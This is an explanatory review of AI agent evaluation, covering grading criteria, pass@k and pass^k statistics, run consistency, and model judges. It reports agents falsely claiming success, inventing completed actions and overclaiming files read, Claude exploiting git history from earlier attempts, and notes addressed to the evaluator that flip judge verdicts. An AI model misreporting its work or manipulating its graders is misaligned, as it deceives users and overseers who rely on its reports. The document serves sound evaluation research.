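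Lu and colleagues try to find such gaps in advance. Each task's author must write a deliberately wrong solution that might pass and a correct one that differs from the reference, then fix the criteria if either gets the wrong verdict. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply this figure to false passes alone in one place and to all misclassifications in another. Cognition made the comparison itself. It keeps the tasks private, which protects them from memorisation but makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

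Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The tasks also changed between versions, so the lower scores could reflect harder tasks, higher standards or additional false fails.

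Thoroughness criteria resemble the fault that OpenAI found in the sympy task, since both fail an agent for something the description never mentioned. But an agent can find a second copy of a bug by looking through the code, while nothing in the sympy description would lead it to the other two issues. OpenAI's investigating agents made a similar distinction by checking whether nearby code and the project's conventions settled what the description left open.

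Some blockers reflect the maintainer's taste more than the code's behaviour. One FrontierCode task is to add a function that prints every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could distinguish this from the maintainer's preferred version. The maintainer made it a blocker anyway, because if someone later changed where the function prints, the first line would go somewhere different from the rest. That is a sensible reason, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a cleanup afterwards.

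A pass on FrontierCode establishes that a patch met one project's written criteria, as far as the tests and the reviewing model could detect. Those criteria cover much more of what developers need than the original tests do. But a pass isn't a decision to merge, and METR's maintainers disagreed with earlier merge decisions on about a third of the human patches. Even merged code can fall short of the standard. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and in one case Cognition's audit found a security hole in the accepted code.

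## Repeated runs: agreement, reliability and correctness

An agent that issues the right refund today may fail the same task tomorrow, even if the model and instructions haven't changed. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. They can then check whether the runs agree with each other and whether they all pass, two checks that people often confuse.

A program can check whether ten runs agree in their final messages, tools or arguments without knowing which of them are correct. This makes agreement easy to check, but it also means that agreement can't establish correctness. Suppose the shop runs its agent ten times on the refund task and grades each run by comparing the final database with the correct one.

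| Ten runs | Same tools in the same order? | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All like A (everything correct) | Yes | 10 |
| All like D (refund on the wrong order) | Yes | 0 |
| Five like A and five like D | Yes | 5 |
| All correct, but with different lookups | No | 10 |
| All like B (no identity check) | Yes | 10 |

If A and D each verify the customer and then call the refund tool once, they differ only in the order number, so comparing their tool sequences can't distinguish them. The agent with varying lookups shows the opposite problem. It always gets the refund right, but it is less consistent than an agent that always refunds the wrong order.

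### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent runs a task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one run passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. If each run passes independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n runs passed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators:

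pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n, that contain only passes. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share that contain only failures. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Ten runs can be grouped into threes in 120 ways. If seven of the runs pass, 35 of those groups contain only passes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is 29.2% and pass@3 is 99.2%. Cubing the observed 70% pass rate would give 34.3% for pass^3. This shortcut is too high on average, because overestimating the pass rate raises its cube by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Counting groups avoids this bias but requires at least k runs to estimate pass^k.

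Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users need consistency. For example, pass@k suits a coding tool whose user can test five patches and keep one that works, but not a refund agent, because a customer can't try ten refunds and keep the best. *BC-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark for business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because its intended users would not keep retrying.

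The choice of which attempt to count can hide or reveal differences between agents. *BIABench* (2026) gave six agents three attempts at each of its tasks in analysing biological images. Five of the six scored within 0.04 of one another on their best attempts, but their worst attempts differed by 0.18.

### Why an average is not enough

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that passes 75% of the time, so its chance of passing all three of three runs is 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation holds for a single task, or for several tasks with the same pass rate. But suppose an agent passes one task every time and another half the time. Its average pass rate is also 75%, while its pass^3 is 100% on the first task and 12.5% on the second, for a mean of about 56%. An agent that always passes three tasks and always fails a fourth also averages 75%, and its mean pass^k is 75% for any k.

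Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a simulated user in *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents.

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The average pass rate is 72.5%. The estimators give a pass^3 of 53% and a pass@3 of 92%, whereas cubing the average would give a pass^3 of 38%. Half the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. The agent's overall quality index, which averages the pass rate with five scores from a model judge, still varied little across the five runs, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The index can stay steady when results on individual tasks change because gains on some tasks largely cancel losses on others.

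The same cancellation occurs in *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery. Two of its agents each attempted 80 problems three times, which gives 320 comparisons between a later attempt and the first. The first attempt succeeded in 70 of these comparisons, and the later attempt also succeeded in 49 of those 70. In the other 250, where the first attempt failed, the later attempt succeeded in 16. The agents lost 21 successes and gained 16, so their overall success rate fell only from 22% to 20%.

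Bjarnason and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 60,000 runs. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives their results for two of the combinations, along with what pass^5 would be if every task had the average pass rate.

| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
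| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |

Both agents are far more reliable than you would expect from their average pass rates, because their passes are concentrated on tasks they nearly always solve. But the number of tasks DeepSWE-preview passes five times in a row is still less than half the number it passes in a typical single run.

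Variation also affects comparisons between agents. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a new agent that scores two points higher in a single run may be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in the study, evaluators need about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

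Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found a similar gap between passing once and passing every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. More recent models are also inconsistent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Sediqin and colleagues treated the earliest of five runs as the one a leaderboard would record. Across five agents, 68 of the 180 tasks that passed in that run failed in at least one of the others. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43.

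### What a clean record proves

Passing every run doesn't show that an agent never fails. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
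| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n. An agent that passed a task in all five runs on *AgentLens* could still fail it almost half the time. With more tasks, an agent is also more likely to get some perfect records by luck. An agent that fails each of 100 tasks 26% of the time would, on average, pass about five of them ten times in a row.

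The limit on the failure rate applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If the agent passes one refund task 60 times, the limit applies to that task. If it passes 60 randomly chosen refund requests once each, the limit applies to the average failure rate over all such requests, but the agent could still fail every time on a rare kind of request.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and have the same failure rate. Runs that share files or hardware may not be independent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier attempts. Several runs can also fail together because the machine has too little memory. If a cache replays one successful run 60 times, the evaluator learns only as much as from one run.

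The share of tasks with unstable results can also change between test sessions. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns with the same configuration, the second on 50 of the original 87 tasks. In the first campaign, 25% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks in the second campaign would have moved, but 23 did. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the model service or the test environment may have changed. They report both results and describe the stability verdict as itself a sample.

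### Why runs differ

The obvious source of variation is the random choice of each token. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but in practice its output still varies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on which other requests a server is processing. A tiny difference may change which token ranks as most likely.

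Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same Django task. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task. This example shows that runs can diverge early, but not that the different wording caused the failure, since later steps also varied. Restarting many runs from each version of token 94 would test whether it did.

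Removing randomness can also make an agent worse. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between runs was one percentage point at both temperatures.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tested several possible causes of unreliability on OSWorld's computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

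In one experiment, researchers tried to remove randomness by setting the temperature of three smaller models to zero and stopping other requests on the server from affecting the models' arithmetic. The share of tasks passed three times in a row (pass^3) rose for two of the models and fell for the third. UI-TARS-1.5, one of the two that improved, had an average pass rate of 29.0% and a pass^3 of 20.5%. These figures would be equal if the model and its surroundings behaved identically every time, so some variation must have remained, perhaps in what the agent saw on the screen.

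They tried other changes on three stronger models. The table gives pass^3 for each.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Retries with specific feedback after a failure | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

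Clearer instructions helped all three models, but part of the gain came from solving more tasks rather than solving them more consistently. Dividing pass^3 by the average pass rate separates the two effects, because it gives the chance that if one run passes, two more will too. For GPT-5 it rose from 79% to 85%, and for Claude from 87% to 92%. For Kimi it fell slightly, from 70% to 69%, so Kimi passed more often without becoming more consistent.

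Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions partly from the evaluation script, so that the instructions stated what the script would check. If a request has two reasonable readings and the script accepts only one, an agent that varies between them will look unreliable, even though every run did something the user might have wanted. Some of the inconsistency across repeated runs therefore comes from a flaw in the task.

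Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but hurt Claude, perhaps because Claude often used code whose effects the plan-writing model couldn't easily see. A second round of planning recovered most of Claude's loss.

### Measuring agreement

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure agreement between runs by checking whether they have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order and consume similar resources. They tested 15 models five times per task on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in different orders.

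Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency for a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. With five runs, the score is 1 if all pass or all fail, 0.36 if four pass and 0.04 if three pass. They designed it this way to separate consistency from ability, but it means that an agent can improve and score worse. If an agent goes from never passing a task to passing four times in five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36.

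This complicates a finding by Rabanser and colleagues that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Consistency in outcomes could also come partly from smaller models failing more tasks on every run. Reporting the shares of tasks that always pass, sometimes pass and never pass would distinguish the two explanations.

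The stability check used by Sediqin and colleagues has the same weakness. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a recorded score of 1.0 on one task but scored zero in all five repeats. The task counted as stable because the repeats agreed with each other, and the recorded score also passed the study's other checks. Sediqin and colleagues disclose this case and also give their totals under a stricter rule that requires the repeats to match the recorded result.

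### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between runs can still be evidence that an answer is correct, provided runs agree more often on tasks the agent gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. If they agree equally often on both, agreement provides no information about correctness.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. The agents could search for documents, read them and give an answer. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, with each model's most common answer to a question taken as its answer.

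| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, among questions answered correctly | 81% | 76% | 32% | 73% |
| Consistent, among questions answered wrongly | 61% | 46% | 25% | 32% |
| Correct, among all questions | 84% | 81% | 78% | 72% |
| Correct, among consistent questions | 87% | 87% | 82% | 85% |

Every model was consistent more often on questions it got right than on questions it got wrong, so consistency was evidence of correctness. It was much stronger evidence for Gemini than for Claude, which was also consistent on most of the questions it got wrong.

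A simple filter is to compare the runs' answers instead of their actions, and accept an answer only when every run gives it. For GPT-5, requiring three runs to agree raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, but left only 55% of the questions answered. Requiring five to agree raised accuracy to 90%, so about one in ten unanimous answers was still wrong. For Gemini, requiring three to agree raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

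Much of the link between consistency and correctness comes from difficulty, since easy questions tend to produce both. Among the easiest questions, consistency made no difference to Claude's accuracy. Among the hardest, the four models were consistent in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of them wrong. That count is high partly because Mehta classed questions as hard if the models mostly got them wrong. About 30% of the 52 were false fails, in which a string comparison rejected a correct answer, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the reference was "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real mistakes. An accuracy figure for consistent answers on one set of questions may therefore be much too high for a harder set.

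Agreement between runs of a single model is limited evidence of correctness because their errors aren't independent. If they were, two runs would rarely give the same wrong answer, since there are many ways to be wrong. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked vision models to follow a path through an image and list its colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. These models were not agents, but agents built on such models may inherit the same systematic errors. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found stable errors in an agent answering HotpotQA questions. The agent answered 62 of 94 questions correctly in at least 80% of runs, but on another 21 it was nearly always wrong and gave the same answer in at least 60% of runs.

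Measured agreement also depends on which part of a run an evaluator compares. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting (1,140 runs). On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly, even when the tool sequences were identical.

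Agreement in the tool sequence had a modest correlation of 0.32 with correctness, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation is partly a product of the grading, because the rubric required certain tool calls. An agent that sometimes leaves out a required tool will have both lower agreement and more failures.

The correlation for arguments was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, but the evidence is weak. With 114 combinations of model and task, the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.30, which includes a correlation almost as strong as the one for tool sequences. Many of the differences were also harmless by nature, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. But arguments also include the order number in a refund call, which is the only difference between runs A and D.

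Yagubyan recommends watching the first two tool calls, since 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so this doesn't show that two calls would be enough to monitor a long run.

### Repeating the grader's mistakes

Repeated passes are only as trustworthy as the grader. An agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% in a single run. A stricter reliability requirement, meaning a larger k, would put it further behind the do-nothing agent unless it passed exactly the same tasks every time.

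Similarly, sixty runs like B would put an upper bound of about 5% on how often the agent fails the database comparison, even though it would have skipped the identity check in every run.

Random grading errors affect pass^k and pass@k differently. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct runs, independently each time, an agent that always succeeds has only a 60% chance of passing all ten runs (pass^10). If it wrongly passes 10% of failed runs, also independently, an agent that never succeeds has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten (pass@10). A model judge that gives different verdicts on the same run can make both kinds of error.

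Stable passes can still have other faults. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 recorded passes by five agents on Agents' Last Exam. Thirty-four were on tasks with stable results, and the benchmark's own grader passed them again when rerun on the saved output. Further checks rejected 15 of the 34, either because the answer could not be traced to any work in the transcript or because the agent had made a false claim about what it had done.

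## Model judges: detecting agents that wrongly report success

The code graders in the previous sections depend on something a person prepared in advance, such as an answer string, a correct database or a set of tests. A shop whose agent serves real customers can't prepare a correct database for each conversation in advance. Developers in this position often use a model judge, which has to detect false successes like runs C and D without that database.

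### What a judge reads and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task, some part of the run, the criteria for a pass and the required format of the verdict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of web agents, gives the judge the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, the first and last screenshots, and a text description of the final page. The judge must explain its reasoning and say whether the actions achieved the goal, answering yes or no. Other prompts also require a confidence score between 0 and 1.

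The criteria can be vague ("Was the customer well served?") or specific. For the refund task, specific criteria would require that the tool results show a refund on order 17, that an identity check came first, and that no other order changed. A judge that applied these criteria correctly to the full transcript would pass run A and fail the other four.

More elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing a judge to score essays, biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. A single written rubric worked best, reducing the average error against expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Splitting the criteria into many small judgements consistently did worse than simpler methods.

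Anthropic's guide recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. In the refund task, all five runs end with the same message, so a judge that reads only that message should answer "Unknown". The evaluator then has to send the unknown cases to a person or another grader, because counting them all as passes or all as fails would misgrade some of them.

### Five judges and 616 false successes

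Pattern matching had found that agents falsely reported success in 616 of 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs (35.6%), and Advani tested directly whether judges can detect false successes like these. The share of failures with a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was almost half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, perhaps because the simulated customer there can check the phone.

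Five models then judged a sample of about 300 runs, split roughly equally between true successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence in that verdict. Advani converted these into a failure score, so "not completed" with confidence 0.9 scores 0.9 and "completed" with confidence 0.9 scores 0.1.

The study uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well these scores separate false successes from true ones. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, counting ties as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.3, and two true successes score 0.4 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on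 average, and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Transcript without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Transcript and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Transcript without any of the agent's messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
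| Transcript and an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Transcript and the full task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification, which lists the expected actions. With about 100 runs of each kind, the sampling error is roughly ±0.08. Most of these scores are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the differences between prompts may be noise. All five judges are at least a year old, so current models may do better.

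Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident wording as evidence of completion. In Advani's comparison of false successes with honest failures, the judges' AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. Both kinds of run failed, so a judge that looked only at the outcome would score about 0.5, but these judges gave much higher failure scores to agents that admitted failing.

A small experiment tested the effect of wording alone. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure, making them confidently claim success without changing the tool calls. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 runs (24%).

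Wording therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agent's messages barely helped. The judges also seem to have had trouble working out from the tool calls whether the agent had done the right thing. Some of the labels may be wrong too, since τ²-bench has had faulty answer keys. An agent that met the customer's request but didn't match a faulty key would be labeled a false success, and a judge that passed it would be marked wrong.

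A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It learns which phrases accompany failure on this benchmark and doesn't check whether the refund exists. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it trained on airline runs and graded retail runs, or the reverse.

Advani also reports that when each flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. These figures aren't comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so this difference doesn't undermine the classifier's lead on that measure.

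### The replication on AppWorld

On AppWorld, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent recorded success 1,425 times (75.8%). This confirms that false success also occurs outside customer service. However, the agents used old models such as GPT-4o, and the count covers only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure.

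The study also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, and suggests that they treated long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. This part of the replication is much weaker because the test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures but no successful runs. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have an AUROC of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 do show that it recognized honest failures more easily than false successes, but the test can't show whether a judge can tell false successes from real ones.

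### Detecting faults that the judge cannot see

A judge can also look much better than it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a script handles every request correctly, then copied runs and inserted one fault into each copy. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Four of the types, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund, leave the agent's final reply unchanged.

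One judge, a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these four faults, although the faults had not changed the request or the reply. Its flags depended on the kind of request. For example, it flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the clean runs in which the refund period had expired.

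Mohammadi addresses this by comparing each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run it was made from. For example, the shop could copy ten correct refund runs and remove the identity check from each copy. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Recall | Paired discrimination |
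|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the final message | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 |
| Reads the transcript | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Flags every run | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |

The last judge looks best by recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. The study included a real judge like this, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

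When the 14-billion-parameter model read the whole transcript and was told to check each step, it flagged every run with any of the four hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination on those faults was 1. The instructions also mattered. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the figure fell to 0.69. It still caught every run in which the agent skipped the check or refunded the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 in which the agent used the wrong tool.

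The step-checking judge usually missed the opposite kind of fault, where the agent did everything right and then added a false claim. In one run the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no such subscription appeared in the run. The judge reviewed all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. Of the four invented sentences Mohammadi used, the judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, and the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A majority vote over three judgements tripled the cost without helping, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

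Inserted faults may also be easier to detect than the faults an agent makes on its own. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 requests, and an automatic checker found faults in 13 of the runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them, along with 4 of the other 47 runs. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The sample is small, but these 7 runs resemble the false successes that Advani's judges missed.

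### Judges in use

*Catching One in Five* examines a judge that reviewed conversations with a food-and-drink ordering agent. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, two of which the automated quality gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had flagged nothing.

*Catching One in Five* acknowledges that the zero reflects how the developers had set up the system more than what the model noticed. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But the scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or did not pass a hard-coded check.

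Many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%).

The judge in WebArena, the benchmark of website tasks, made a simpler mistake on a task that asked for the duration of a route. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the checklist study by Zhu and colleagues, the benchmark accepted "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53 minutes, when the correct answer was 63. A few lines of code could have done the sum and compared the numbers, so there was little reason to use a language model for this part of the grading.

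### When people side with the judge

Coded graders also make mistakes, sometimes more than model judges do. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested web agents on 65 simulated websites and graded every run twice. Coded verifiers checked the log of requests the agent had sent to the websites. A judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash read that log, the screenshots and written criteria for each step of the task. A person then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing either verdict. These runs were chosen to include many on which the two graders disagreed.

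| Verdicts | All runs | Runs audited | Judge right | Verifiers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Only the verifiers pass | 81 | 24 | 7 | 19 |

The two counts in the last row add up to 26, but they should add up to 24 because exactly one grader is right about each of those 24 runs. Correcting either count would change that grader's overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

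The person sided with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the verifiers on most of the runs that only they had passed. When the graders disagreed, the one that passed the run was usually right, so both graders erred mainly by being too strict. After weighting the sample to represent all runs, Pham-Dinh and colleagues estimate that the judge was right 92.2% of the time and the verifiers 88.9%. The 95% intervals overlap a lot, so the judge may not be more accurate.

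Most of the errors were probably in runs where the graders agreed. In the second row, both graders had wrongly failed 3 of the 30 audited runs. If that share holds for all 2,256 such runs, about 226 of them were successes. That is several times the judge's estimated errors in the two rows of disagreements combined. An evaluator who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed these errors.

The judge had been right 98.2% of the time on an easier test, which used human demonstrations and shortened or empty versions of them. That was six percentage points higher than its accuracy on runs by actual agents.

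Agreement figures like these need a comparison with chance. If 95% of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. In the study of the ordering agent, the two people agreed on 90% of conversations, but defects were so rare that chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so κ was only 0.61. In the web study, κ was 0.84 between the judge and a person, and 0.86 between two people. The 0.86 excludes nine runs where at least one person was unsure.

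Judges also did well on phone tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs across 59 apps and had two to four people label each one. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots from the run, matched the final labels 90.9% of the time. Pairs of labellers agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements and settling on final labels, so the two figures don't show that the judge is better than people.

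A simple prompt did about as well as more complicated methods from existing benchmarks, much as Dev and colleagues found for written answers. Showing the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. Models with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. On the hardest runs, one model mostly erred by rejecting successful runs, and another by accepting failed ones.

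### What separates the good results from the bad

A judge can be about 90% accurate and still miss more than half of false successes. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed, and that 18 of the 50 failures are false successes, roughly the share on τ²-bench. A judge that correctly grades all 50 successes and the 32 other failures, but catches only 8 of the 18 false successes, is right about 90 runs. The phone and web studies include failures of every kind, many of them probably obvious, whereas Advani's main test compares successes only with false successes.

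The judges that did well also had evidence independent of the agent's account, such as screenshots or a log kept by the website. But Advani's judges had transcripts with tool results and still did badly, so access to evidence isn't enough. The web judge also had criteria for each step, and the successful judge in Mohammadi's study was told to check the steps one by one. Differences between the models and tasks may explain some of the gap too, since no study tested the same judge in both settings.

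Code can make the judge's job easier by establishing the facts first. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents claim to have read files they never opened. Code records which files' contents reached the agent. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gets this record along with the agent's final reply and report, but no transcript. It only has to decide whether the agent claimed more than the record supports. A shop could do the same by giving its judge the closing message and the current records of the customer's orders. The judge could then spot the false claims in runs C and D, but it would still need the transcript to notice the missing identity check in run B.

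A reference answer can help in a similar way. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 inexpensive judges that return probabilities without writing reasoning. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct answer from two, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. With a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the 94.7% that Claude Opus 5.5 reached by reasoning without a reference. But on RewardBench 2, a reference lowered the scores of the strongest of these judges, perhaps because some tasks there have several good answers. These tests used single responses rather than agent runs.

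In the same study, Subramanian took the wrong answer in each pair and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 17% to 49% of the correct verdicts from nine inexpensive judges, but less than 5% from the other five and 0.4% from Claude Opus 5.5. An agent writes much of what its judge reads, so evaluators should test for this weakness before they rely on a judge.

### Correcting the score

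The first section gave a formula that estimates the true success rate p from the observed pass rate q, the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

The judge flags a share 1 − a of failed runs and a share b of successful ones, so the denominator is the difference between the two flag rates. Paired discrimination is the same difference measured on matched runs. If the difference is zero, the judge flags failed and successful runs at the same rate, and the correction can't be calculated.

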